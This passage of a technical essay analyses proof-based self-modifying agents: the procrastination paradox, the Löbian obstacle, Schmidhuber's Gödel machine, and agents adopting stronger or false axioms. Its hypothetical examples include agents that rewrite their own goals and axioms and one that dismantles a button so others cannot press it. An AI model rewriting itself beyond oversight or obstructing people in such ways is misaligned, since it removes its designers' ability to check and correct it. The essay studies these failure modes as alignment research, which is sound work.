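Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning go wrong in infinite decision problems and such situations seem very unlikely to arise. Benja Fallenstein had anticipated this objection in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post from the 2013 workshop, conceding that we probably live in a finite world. But standard mathematics can describe infinite worlds, so an agent that reasons in PA or ZFC can reason about them. If some form of self-trust leads to absurd conclusions in a well-defined infinite world, it should be possible to turn the story into a formal proof of a contradiction, which the agent could then use in any situation. The endless wait therefore works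 well as a way of detecting bad axioms, even though it is a weak forecast of what machines will do. The same axioms also fail in the register example, which takes two agents and a single action.

### Why an agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button

If the agent reasons in ZFC instead of T*, it can't use line 4 of the argument, because ZFC has no axiom that lets it infer "waiting is fine" from "the next version has proved that waiting is fine".

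If ZFC is sound, no suggester can offer a different proof of the same conclusion, however clever or hostile it is. The suggester in this model is a deterministic program, and every step looks the same to it, so it makes the same proposal each time. If it offered a valid proof in ZFC that waiting is at least as good as pressing, every version would wait, waiting would be worth 0, and ZFC would have proved something false. The verifier therefore has nothing to accept, so the agent takes its fallback and presses the button at the first step.

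Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any method of overcoming the obstacle must also avoid the paradox. They note that two separate attempts had already failed to do this, including a system that uses probabilities in place of proofs.

This protection also stops the agent from handing over the job when that would be better. Suppose its own arm presses the button nine times out of ten, and it could build a successor with a stronger arm. If the successor acts on proofs and its behaviour is too complicated to predict, the agent cannot approve it, so it uses its own arm and accepts a 10 per cent chance of failure. The agent cannot distinguish this case from the endless wait, because in both it would have to rely on a proof it has not seen.

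### True axioms and misplaced trust

T* is inconsistent, but the endless wait can happen even when an agent's axioms are consistent and true. If ZFC is sound, one example is an agent that reasons in ZFC and also uses the rule described earlier, which looked safe from outside and approves any successor with the same verifier, theory and goal.

The rule approves waiting because waiting leaves the agent's code unchanged, so the next version has the same verifier, theory and goal. Every version applies the rule and waits, so none of them presses the button, even though the agent has proved no false theorems. The reason to trust a successor was that, apart from its fallback, it acted only with a valid proof. An agent with the new rule can also act on the rule alone, so that reason no longer holds once the rule is added.

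*Naturalistic trust among AIs* has a parable about this. A young mathematician tells a colleague about a surprising theorem. She believes it because her thesis advisor told her, and she has established that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and never accepts a claim without checking it. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on back through an infinite past. Each has good grounds for trusting the one before, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

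According to Fallenstein, something must get smaller with each link, so that the chain ends after finitely many steps at someone who actually proved the result. In the descending chain of theories, the strength of the axioms gets smaller. Nik Weaver, who gave a tutorial at the workshop on his response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, suggested using the number of layers of provability instead. His agent may act if PA proves that the action is safe, or proves that PA proves it, or proves that PA proves that PA proves it, and so on for any finite number of layers. Suppose another machine displays a useful lemma together with its number of layers, say 1,584. The agent can use the lemma, but if it passes the lemma on, it must attach a number of at least 1,585. The number therefore falls at each step as the lemma is traced back, until the trace reaches an actual proof. If the machine displays the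 lemma without a number, the agent cannot use it, even though the machine may reason just as the agent does.

One commenter objected that the parable has a simple solution, in which the first advisor announces only theorems with proofs and each later advisor trusts the one before. That works for results handed down from the past, but the agents in the button example rely on versions that don't exist yet, and without a deadline there is no last version to fill the first advisor's role.

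### An axiom that is consistent and false

Axioms can also mislead an agent that trusts nobody. This invented example again uses PA+¬Con(PA) and the program M, which halts only if it finds a proof of 0=1 in PA. M runs forever because no such proof exists.

The goal is again that somebody press the button, but this time pressing it now would interrupt other work and is worth only 0.9. Pressing it at any later time is worth 1. The fallback is to press now. The suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with a very short program that runs M and presses the button when M halts. It attaches this proof in PA+¬Con(PA):

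1. Some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA, by the axiom ¬Con(PA).
2. M checks every proof in turn, so it reaches that one and halts.
3. The new program then presses the button.
4. The proposed action is therefore worth 1, which is more than the fallback's 0.9.

The verifier accepts the proof, the agent installs the program, and the program waits forever. As in the procrastination paradox, nobody presses the button, but here no version relies on another's reasoning, and the replacement does not reason at all. Requiring every rewrite to be strictly better than the fallback would not have prevented this.

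Watching M run would not correct the mistake, because even after a billion steps without a result, PA+¬Con(PA) proves that M has not halted yet and still proves that it will halt later.

PA+¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, because it contains PA and asserts that PA is inconsistent. A designer could reject any theory that does this, but the test would miss PA+¬Con(ZFC), which is also consistent and false if ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that PA+¬Con(ZFC) is consistent, so if PA+¬Con(ZFC) proved its own inconsistency, adding ¬Con(ZFC) to ZFC would create a contradiction, and it doesn't if ZFC is consistent. An agent that reasons in PA+¬Con(ZFC) would wait just as confidently for a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC to find one.

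If a theory of this kind is consistent and contains PA, it never proves a false claim of the form "this program will never do X". If the program did X at some step, PA could prove that by tracing the program up to that step, and the theory would contradict itself. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses this fact in a proposed repair and gives "do not destroy the world" as a goal that can take this form, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the world. The goal of eventually pressing the button does not take this form. Deadlines also help. If the press has to come within a million steps, PA can prove by calculation that M will not have halted by then, so the suggester's proof fails. Comparisons between expected utilities, which the target theorem requires, take the "never do X" form only under further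 conditions.

Some serious proposals have also used axioms that are consistent but false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories, each proving the next sound, and Fallenstein observes that these theories are consistent but unsound.

None of these agents presses the button, but a designer would have to look for the fault in different places. A proof of 0=1 exposes the fault in T*, and anyone who knows Löb's theorem can write one down. PA+¬Con(PA) never proves 0=1, so the designer needs some reason from outside the theory to think that its axioms are true. Checking the axioms and theorems of the agent that combines ZFC with the approval rule would reveal nothing wrong. The designer can find that mistake only by following the whole chain of versions and asking which one will press the button.

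## The Gödel machine, a program allowed to rewrite its own axioms

A chain of versions is even harder to follow if each version can have different axioms from the one before, as in the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a program that can rewrite all of its own software, including its axioms and its proof searcher, once it has proved from its present axioms that the rewrite is useful.

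Schmidhuber had a practical reason for leaving no part of the Gödel machine fixed. Marcus Hutter's earlier general problem solvers look for good programs using a proof searcher that cannot be modified, so they keep any inefficiency it starts with. Schmidhuber says this typically slows them by a factor of far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine can remove such a slowdown if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

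### Six kinds of axiom

The machine runs for a limited number of steps, T. Its initial software, p, has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary program for dealing with the environment, such as a learning algorithm, and the other is the proof searcher. The software also contains the axioms, which are of six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the contents of memory from one step to the next.
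- Reward axioms give the cost of computing and acting, and the value of certain inputs. A robot might lose points when it bumps into something.
- Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on the machine's outputs. They may be very loose, for example that some computable probability distribution produces the inputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
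- Initial state axioms list what was in memory at the start, including p itself.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

A typical goal is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step t to the end of the machine's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The initial state axioms describe the software that contains them. This apparent circularity is harmless because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

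In the suggester–verifier design, a designer can change the theory T or the function EU without changing the other. In the Gödel machine, the definition of the goal is one of the axioms, so rewriting the axioms can also change the goal.

The machine can also add its observations as theorems, using an instruction that reads part of its memory and records the contents with the time attached. A careless axiom about the environment is therefore dangerous. If the axioms of a greenhouse machine imply that the thermometer never shows more than 40 degrees, and one day it shows 41, the machine can derive a contradiction, and from that it can prove anything. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems. For example, an axiom that gives readings above 40 a probability of 0.001 is compatible with a reading of 41.

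### From a proof to a rewrite

Finding a proof by listing all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of that proof. The searcher instead tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that depends on its length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of five instructions gets a share of about 1 in 100,000. The searcher then finds any proof that this program would write, but may take about 100,000 times as long as the program would alone. This factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, and a later rewrite may reduce it.

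These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation. No invalid step can get in, so the machine has no need of a separate verifier. A program can also write a proposed rewrite, called switchprog, into a reserved part of memory. The machine runs switchprog only after it has proved the target theorem:

u(switch to switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep running p at time t₁)

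The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and making the switch both take time. The right-hand side covers everything p would later do, including any other rewrite its searcher would find.

Once it has control, switchprog may overwrite everything except a few hardware variables, such as the clock. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites to be modest. The machine might change how it divides its time between acting and searching, or try likely proofs earlier. In an environment where repeating one simple action forever earns the highest reward, it might delete its proof searcher.

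*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) says the machine may also change its axioms, "provided this is provably useful according to the old axioms". Its example is a machine that adds theorems it has already derived, which shortens later proofs but doesn't make the theory any stronger. But the design allows any new set of axioms if the machine can prove from the old ones that installing it raises utility.

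Once the machine replaces its axioms, the old ones no longer directly control its rewrites. Suppose the greenhouse machine reasons from axioms A on Monday, when it installs a version that reasons from axioms B. To rewrite itself again on Wednesday, the new version needs a proof from B, or no proof at all if Monday's rewrite removed that requirement. Axioms A affect Wednesday's rewrite only through Monday's proof, which compared expected reward over the rest of the machine's life and so had to account for what later versions would do.

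Schmidhuber considers this one of the main points of the design. A critic might ask what prevents the second or third change from being destructive, and he answers that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the changes that follow from it. The target theorem is slightly weaker than that because it concerns a total. A proof can therefore be correct even if a later rewrite does some harm, as long as gains elsewhere outweigh it.

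### The global optimality theorem

According to the main theorem about the machine, if somebody has supplied a formal utility function u and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is globally optimal. This means that starting switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof compares the machine's two options at t₁, which are to run switchprog or to keep searching. The second option includes every alternative the searcher would find later, and there may be infinitely many. If one of these made it better to keep searching, a machine with consistent axioms could not have proved that switching was better.

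Suppose the greenhouse would earn 80 points this season with its present scheduling routine and 90 with a new one. If the searcher would find a third routine in time to earn 95, waiting is worth 95, and the target theorem for the 90-point routine is false. If the searcher would never find the third routine, waiting is worth 80 and the machine may switch, even though a better routine exists. "Globally optimal" therefore means better than anything this machine would otherwise have done, which may be far from the best that any program could do.

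Consistency is too weak a condition here, as it was for the suggester–verifier design, because the target theorem has to be true. For example, the environment axioms might include the false claim that a certain untried fertiliser doubles the crop. Nothing the machine has observed contradicts the claim, so the axioms are consistent. The machine proves that it should switch to a program that spreads the fertiliser everywhere, and the crop dies. Both conditions of the theorem held, but the rewrite was worse than waiting. Replacing "consistent" with "sound" makes the theorem correct, but logic alone cannot establish that axioms about greenhouses are sound.

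### Improvements that the machine must ignore

Schmidhuber notes that the design's main limit is that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some such improvements exist even for a machine with unlimited time. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs are too long for its memory or lifetime. For some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves a target theorem, so it runs its initial software to the end.

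Schmidhuber dismisses this worry too quickly. He expects people to do little better where nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, but what can be proved depends on the axioms, and people who accept more axioms than the machine has can prove more than it can. For example, a machine whose only mathematics is PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, but any mathematician who accepts a little set theory can. Engineers also adopt many improvements because tests went well, without any proof.

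Schmidhuber has a stronger answer to a different worry, that Rice's theorem leaves only trivial improvements provable. The theorem states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they compute a function with a given non-trivial property. It covers all programs and functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life needs to prove something about one rewrite and a limited number of events.

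### A new machine with the same theory

Fallenstein and Soares asked in 2014 whether their results carried over to Gödel machines. Suppose a Gödel machine could rewrite itself as another Gödel machine with the same axioms. To prove that the new machine will do well, the original machine has to trust proofs that the new one has yet to find, so it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Schmidhuber's papers of 2003 and 2009 came before this objection. Their claim that one proof covers all later changes is still true if the machine has such a proof and its axioms are sound. Such a proof is hard to obtain, however, when the later changes themselves depend on proofs.

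Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worthwhile, since the change takes hardly any time compared with the machine's lifetime. The faster machine would find the same proofs sooner, which is an advantage if the axioms are sound. But if they contain a contradiction, it may also reach a disastrous rewrite sooner, perhaps one that the slower machine would never have reached in its lifetime. To prove that faster is better, the machine has to rule this out, but consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

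Because its lifetime is limited, the machine could instead prove only that its successor will find no contradiction in the steps that remain. But the lower bounds on the length of such proofs apply too, so the machine could spend much of its lifetime on the proof.

### A fallback that might be inconsistent

The fallback in the greenhouse example of the suggester–verifier design was to leave the vents alone, and its value was easy to work out. A Gödel machine's fallback is to keep running its current software. Fallenstein and Soares describe this as rewriting the agent into a suggester–verifier agent with the same kind of fallback, and so on without end.

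The value of this fallback depends on which proofs the present searcher will find. If the axioms were inconsistent, the searcher could find a proof in favour of any rewrite, and it might happen to find one for the best rewrite. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule this out. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback.

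Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself if the change will not make things worse. This helps only when the change achieves the highest possible value. In the register example, no result pays more than $20, so a rewrite that immediately writes 2 and 6 is provably at least as good as continuing to search. But if a new greenhouse routine is worth 90 points out of a possible 100, the machine still has to prove that its present software would not later find one worth 95.

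The comparison is also easy when every delay loses reward. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a program that spends a very long set-up phase earning nothing, although repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the highest possible reward. Suppose each press earns 1 point, the most any step can earn, and 1,000 steps remain. Pressing from now on earns 1,000 points. One more step of set-up leaves at most 999, even if the searcher then finds the perfect program through a contradiction. The strict target theorem is therefore provable, and Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion is too broad for a machine that loses something irrecoverable with each step of delay. Their conclusion holds when further thought might make up for the delay, which is also when a machine has a reason to keep a proof searcher.

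### The asteroid

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised a different objection, that the machine could accept a small improvement when a much larger one might be possible. If an asteroid threatened all 7 billion people on Earth, a plan that saved 1,000 of them would be better than the present course, so a rule that requires only an improvement would permit it. The rule would not require the agent to look for a plan that saves the rest.

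The example is a strong objection to an agent with a simple fixed fallback. If the fallback is to do nothing and let everyone die, almost any rescue passes the test. Schmidhuber's target theorem is more demanding because it compares switching now with keeping the present software, including whatever that software would find later. He had already considered whether the machine might greedily settle for the first small gain, and answered with the optimality theorem. If the searcher would find a plan for saving everyone in time, switching to the 1,000-person plan is worse than waiting, and the machine will not prove otherwise from sound axioms. If the searcher would not find one in time, saving 1,000 is the better of the machine's two options.

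He also describes how a machine can act quickly and still look for a better option. Suppose a robot's fridge is empty at eight in the evening and the shops close at half past. The robot has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should set off, and leave the route and tomorrow's meals for later. Similarly, a machine could start rescuing the first 1,000 people and keep searching for something better, provided that the first rescue does not use up the only rocket.

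This defence relies on the comparison that Fallenstein and Soares say the machine can seldom make. If the plan to save 1,000 people would use up the rocket, the machine can approve it only after proving that its own search would not produce anything better before the impact. Without that proof it keeps searching, perhaps until it is too late to save anybody. A fixed fallback makes the proof much easier but lets the agent settle for saving 1,000. Neither choice of fallback gives the designer both high standards and prompt action.

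### From the design to language models

Nobody is known to have built a full Gödel machine. Schmidhuber presented the design as theory and left open which useful theorems a builder should add as axioms so that the initial proof searcher doesn't have to prove them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the machine as the strictest mathematical form of a system that improves its own capacity to improve, and reports that no deployed system has convincingly reached that level. Some recent systems, including the Darwin and Statistical Gödel Machines, borrow the name but rely on tests and statistics instead of proofs of utility.

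Zhang and colleagues attribute this retreat to the "uncomputable verification guarantees" of the original. But checking a proof of a target theorem is a routine computation. The difficulty is that no program can decide in general whether a proposed change is an improvement.

They also restate the design with language models in mind. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1930s result in logic which implies that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. They use it to construct a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine, evaluates possible changes and then makes them. They prove that this program can modify every part of itself and that, under a suitable definition of equivalent rewrites, it is equivalent to a Gödel machine. The global optimality theorem therefore applies to it under the same conditions, and an equivalent program that acts only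 on proofs has the same trouble trusting its successors.

A language model would need an adequate description of its own parameters and of the machinery that runs them, though not necessarily a copy of every weight. Zhang and colleagues reviewed experiments on how well current models can describe, predict and correct themselves, and found only what they call quasi-introspection. The models monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings or full authority to change them. A Gödel machine has that access from its first step, because its hardware and initial state axioms describe the whole system. Somebody would have to write those axioms for a language model, along with others about the world it acts in.

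## Whether an agent can adopt stronger axioms

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that an agent's first axioms will leave some truths unprovable, however long the list is. A capable agent would have good reasons to want the missing truths as new axioms. But an agent bound by fixed axioms will not necessarily strengthen them, because it can be unable to approve an addition even when its reasons for making it are excellent.

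### Reasons to want more axioms

A stronger theory can prove that more rewrites are useful. For example, a machine with the reflection axioms for PA could approve rewrites whose value depends on Goodstein's theorem.

Stronger axioms also shorten the proofs of things the agent could already prove. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function, which is now called his speed-up theorem. In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short argument for the case where a single axiom is added. Let α be a sentence that T does not prove, and let ψ be any sentence. In T+α, the sentence "α or ψ" has a proof barely longer than the sentence itself, because it follows from α. In T, "α or ψ" has a proof exactly when T+¬α proves ψ.

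If some computable function limited how much longer the proofs in T could be, a program could decide whether T+¬α proves ψ by checking whether any proof in T up to that limit ends in "α or ψ". But T+¬α is a consistent theory that contains arithmetic, and no program can decide what such a theory proves. So there is no computable limit.

An agent would benefit from shorter proofs of sentences more useful than contrived-looking ones like "α or ψ". One example is the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction that is at most n characters long. A parent needs to prove this before it can trust a successor whose reading limit is n characters. PA has only long proofs of the claim, but in PA+Con(PA) it is a special case of the axiom Con(PA), so the length of its proof grows only with the number of digits in n.

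*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a related difficulty. A machine reasons in a theory S and may act only once it has proved a sentence A. It finds a short proof that S proves A, along with an algorithm for writing out the proof of A, but that proof is far too long for the machine to finish, so it can't act. Reflection for S would let it infer A from "S proves A". Stronger axioms would therefore also let the machine trust its own reasoning.

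### Adding consistency again and again

Let C0 be PA, and let each theory C(n+1) be Cn plus the axiom Con(Cn), which states that Cn is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, each theory is stronger than the one before, and if the axioms of PA are true, so are the axioms of every later theory. Each step can add a reflection principle instead of a consistency statement. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that adding reflection to a consistent theory always produces a proper extension. The strongest version of reflection in common use is uniform reflection, whose axioms have the form ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)).

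The sequence can continue past the finite numbers. Let Cω collect the axioms of every Cn. Cω doesn't prove its own consistency either, so C(ω+1) adds Con(Cω), and so on through the ordinals. Alan Turing studied such sequences in a 1939 paper on what he called ordinal logics. A machine can't store an infinite ordinal, so it needs a program to represent one. A program that lists 0, 1, 2 and so on can serve as a notation for ω, and the theory then takes its axioms from the stages that the program lists. Many different programs are notations for the same ordinal, and Turing found that the choice among them greatly affects what the theory can prove.

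He proved that every true sentence of the form "this program never halts" has a proof at stage ω+1, provided that one picks a suitable notation. For example, let N be a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. A second program lists stages like this:

1. It lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, while running N one step at a time.
2. If N ever halts, it lists the stage immediately after the one that it is itself defining.

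Let K be the theory whose axioms are those of all the listed stages. The next stage is then K+Con(K). This definition is circular, but the device that lets the axioms of T* mention T* makes it legitimate. Working in K+Con(K), suppose that N halts. The list then includes the stage K+Con(K), so Con(K) is already an axiom of K. A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so K is inconsistent. This contradicts the axiom Con(K), so N never halts.

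If N never halts, the second program lists only 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is a genuine notation for ω and every axiom of K+Con(K) is true. But nobody can learn from this proof whether N halts, because if N does halt, K+Con(K) is inconsistent and still proves that N never halts. To know that K+Con(K) deserves trust, one has to know that the second program is a genuine notation, which amounts to knowing that N never halts.

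Solomon Feferman went further in 1962 by using uniform reflection in place of consistency. With suitable notations, his theories together prove every true sentence of arithmetic. No program can list all those sentences, so no program can pick out all the suitable notations. The difficulty is in choosing the notation, since adding reflection at each step is routine.

Georg Kreisel proposed a more cautious procedure, which Weaver (2007) describes and criticises in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*. A reasoner may move to the theory at stage a only after proving, in a theory already accepted, that a is an ordinal notation. Feferman showed that this procedure, started from a reasonable theory of numbers and sets of numbers, never reaches the ordinal Γ0, which lies far beyond ε0. The procedure also cannot reach every truth, because a machine could follow it.

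### What a program can add by itself

Suppose an agent adds axioms by any rule, with no outside input, and never removes one. Someone could run the agent, write down each axiom as it appears, and derive the consequences of the axioms so far. This would list every theorem the agent will ever have, so the set of those theorems is computably enumerable.

Gödel's theorem as stated earlier requires that a machine can decide whether a formula is an axiom, whereas the agent only produces a list of axioms. William Craig's method for solving this problem replaces the nth axiom on the list with a formula that repeats it n times, joined by "and". A machine can then test a formula by counting the repetitions and running the list that far. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to the theory formed by all the axioms the agent ever adopts, and if this theory is consistent, it leaves some sentence undecided.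 The agent never decides that sentence, even if it adds Con(T) for its current theory T a thousand times a second.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a similar result about which questions an agent can answer. Lu treats everything the agent can revise as data, including its method of improving itself, so one fixed machine can simulate all the revisions in turn. If the agent eventually answers every instance of some yes-or-no question correctly, a fixed program with the same outside information could have done so too. Self-revision alone therefore cannot let an agent decide which programs halt. Lu applies this to Gödel machines, because their proof searchers are also data. Lu adds that the result does not limit practical improvement, since an agent can keep getting faster and more useful while the class of questions it can decide in principle stays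 the same.

An agent could adopt a much stronger theory, and approve many rewrites that it had to ignore before, without contradicting Lu's theorem. For any consistent theory that contains arithmetic and has axioms a machine can recognise, deciding what it proves is exactly as hard as deciding which programs halt. PA and ZFC are therefore equally hard to decide, although ZFC proves far more. Lu shows that no fixed finite string enlarges the class of questions an agent can decide, and this covers a single new axiom, which is a finite string that a programmer could have included from the start.

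An endless supply of well-chosen axioms would be different. Lu gives the example of an infinite row of information services, one for each number. Each service answers either "yes" or "no" to every question, always giving the same answer, so each is trivial to program. Yet the pattern of services can encode the solution to the halting problem. The information lies in which service is assigned to each number, just as in Turing's construction it lies in which program is used as the notation.

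If an agent can withdraw axioms, its axioms can converge to a set that is not computably enumerable, meaning that no program can list it. Suppose the agent assumes of each program that it never halts, and withdraws that assumption if it sees the program halt. It changes its mind at most once about each program, and its final opinions are all correct. In the limit, its axioms include every truth of the form "this program never halts". But Lu proves that no general procedure can certify when such an opinion has become final, because that procedure would decide which programs halt. A proof-based agent that used these opinions as axioms might therefore take an irreversible action based on one it later had to withdraw.

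*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) treats undecidability as the driving force of an open-ended intelligence, whereas Lu treats it as a boundary. When a search for a proof of x stalls at a premise b, the proposed architecture constructs two candidate successors, one with b as a new axiom and one with ¬b. Both are consistent if the old theory leaves b undecided, but one is inconsistent if the old theory decides b and the search gave up too soon. No general procedure can distinguish these cases in advance, so the architecture has to select a successor without relying on proof. Each successor has its own undecided sentences, so the process can start again.

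These authors also concede that a closed program can't keep producing new information. They measure the information in a history of theories by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A closed agent's first n extensions can be recomputed from its initial code and n, so its history contains only about 2 log₂ n bits more information than its code. If each extension is to add a fixed amount of new information, most of it has to come from outside, for example from other agents. Hegelich and colleagues add that the sequence of theories can continue forever but need not, and that later theories need not be better. Incompleteness therefore allows an agent to adopt new axioms but doesn't force it to.

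A more serious weakness is that their admissible successors must be consistent but need not be sound. PA+¬Con(PA) qualifies, because it is consistent and settles a sentence that PA leaves open. They expect later reasoning, checks of relative consistency and an evaluation of the results to remove bad candidates. But an agent that selected axioms by relative consistency would choose the false PA+¬Con(PA) over PA+Con(PA). PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is PA+¬Con(PA), which is a formalized version of Gödel's second theorem. PA cannot prove the same about PA+Con(PA), because PA+Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency.

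### Four ways to use a stronger theory

Let T be PA and T′ be PA+Con(PA), whose additional axiom is true. The agent's verifier accepts only proofs in T, and good(b) again means that action b is at least as good as the fallback. Whether the agent can benefit from T′ depends on how it uses T′.

An agent can use the stronger theory T′ to search for proofs, but its verifier still accepts only proofs in T. The suggester may therefore reason from any axioms, including false ones. For example, T′ might prove that a proof of good(b) exists in T, which would make a long search for it worthwhile. The agent may find proofs sooner this way, but it still can't take any action that T does not support. It also loses the benefit of shorter proofs in T′ because it has to write out the long ones in T. A Gödel machine has less freedom, since it must prove that a change to its proof searcher is useful before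 making it.

Letting T′ govern action means installing a successor whose verifier accepts proofs in T′. To trust the successor's proofs, the agent has to prove in T, for each action b that the successor might take on the strength of a proof,

□′good(b) → good(b)

where □′ means provability in T′. Every proof in T is also a proof in T′, and T can verify this. If T proves the formula above, it therefore also proves □good(b) → good(b), and by Löb's theorem it proves good(b). So T can endorse the verdict of T′ on an action only if T has a proof of its own that the action is good. Con(PA) is true, but its truth doesn't help, because T cannot prove it.

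The agent can still install the successor if T proves that every action available to it is harmless. Suppose the successor's code allows it only to set the greenhouse vents between 20 and 40 per cent open. If T proves that every such setting is at least as good as the fallback, the verifier can approve the successor without trusting its reasoning. The successor may choose the setting by proofs in T′, by proofs in the inconsistent theory T*, or at random. The permitted actions must not include removing the restriction, since the successor could then take actions that T has not proved harmless.

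A Gödel machine can prove that it should adopt stronger axioms, but only where its old axioms have already ruled out harm. The machine tests whether installing new software raises utility, and new axioms can pass as part of useful software even if the old ones do not imply them. For instance, if every permitted action yields more utility than further searching would, the machine can prove that it should switch to a program that uses T′ to choose among them. Hegelich and colleagues argue instead that such a machine never gets beyond what its first axioms imply, and they quote Schmidhuber's remark about replacing axioms with theorems derived from the old ones.

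In the remaining case, the agent approves the stronger axioms based on evidence or a looser criterion. Mathematicians have reasoned from axioms like PA's for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and an agent could treat this as strong evidence for Con(PA). Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. An agent that adopted T′ on these grounds would no longer be strictly proof-based.

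A designer could also keep requiring proofs but change which sentences the agent must prove before it acts. Weaver's rule about layers of provability, for example, accepts a proof that A is provable (□A) in place of a proof of A. If PA is sound, this rule allows a PA agent no new actions, because any sentence that PA proves to be provable has a proof in PA. The agent just doesn't have to write that proof out, so it gets some of the benefit of shorter proofs without a new axiom.

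Weaver finds the rule too narrow, because two other kinds of result ought to license action as well. The agent might prove "A or □A" without proving either half. Or it might need ∀n A(n) and have only a proof of ∀n □A(n), which means that PA proves each instance separately. Both extensions take the agent beyond PA:

- Let A be Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent in PA to ¬□G. Then "G or □G" is a trivial theorem. A rule that accepts it in place of G lets the agent act on G, and PA proves that G is equivalent to Con(PA).
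- Let A(n) mean that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in PA. If n codes no such proof, a calculation in PA confirms it. If n does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves ∀n □A(n). But ∀n A(n) is Con(PA) itself.

An agent with either licensing rule has in effect adopted T′ through that rule, even though Con(PA) is not among its axioms.

Under a strict proof requirement, the agent can therefore use T′ to generate suggestions and to choose among actions already proved harmless in T. It can take an action supported by T′ but not by T only if the requirement has a gap. Programmers may create a gap deliberately, by adding the axiom themselves or writing a looser rule, or accidentally, for instance by writing a requirement that covers changes to the agent's own code but not the construction of a separate machine.

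### One goal under three theories

New axioms can change what an agent does without changing the wording of its goal. Suppose the agent must decide whether to press a button, and M is again the program that looks for a contradiction in PA. Pressing is worth 1 if M never halts and 0 if it halts. Not pressing is the fallback, worth 0.5 either way.

An agent that reasons in PA can't prove that M halts or that it doesn't, so it does not press the button. If the agent adds Con(PA) as an axiom, it proves that M never halts, and the verifier permits it to press. If it adds ¬Con(PA) instead, it proves that M halts and that pressing would be a mistake. It might then approve a plan to dismantle the button so that nobody else could press it. An agent reasoning in PA alone would have no proof to support that plan.

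Pressing is worth 1 for all of these agents, because M in fact never halts, though an onlooker might think the agents have different goals. The new axiom changed what the agent could prove about its goal, but not what the goal meant. The true axiom made the agent's actions fit the goal better, and the false one made them fit it worse.

The agent in plain PA judges these changes poorly. Suppose it can install either of the other two as its successor for this one decision, and that each would decide within a day. The agent can then trace each successor's code and prove in PA what that successor will do. The successor with Con(PA) will press the button, but PA can't prove that pressing is worth at least 0.5, so the verifier rejects that successor even though its added axiom is true. The successor with ¬Con(PA) will leave the button alone, which is exactly as good as the fallback, so the verifier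 accepts it even though its added axiom is false. PA proves that this does no harm if the successor makes only this decision. If the successor makes other decisions too, the parent's proof has to cover those as well.

Some goals have a less definite meaning. Fallenstein and Soares define expected utility in the language of set theory, which can also express the goal "press only if the continuum hypothesis is true". The hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute or prove it. No program's behaviour corresponds to the hypothesis in the way that M's behaviour corresponds to Con(PA). Feferman argued that the hypothesis is not a definite mathematical problem. If he was right, an agent that adds it or its negation to its axioms is partly deciding what its goal means.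 Designers can avoid this uncertainty by stating goals in terms of what particular programs do, where possible.

### Whether trust in a theory requires more axioms

Even if the agent can't prove that it should adopt Con(PA), perhaps anyone who accepts PA ought to accept Con(PA) too. According to the implicit commitment thesis, accepting a theory commits a person to reflection for that theory, even if they haven't noticed.

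Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, review a derivation of this conclusion for theories of arithmetic from two modest-looking assumptions. The first is invariance, which means that two theories carry the same commitments if a quick mechanical procedure can turn the proofs of each into proofs of the other. The second is a generalisation principle, which means that if a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory T, then anyone who accepts T is committed to ∀x φ(x).

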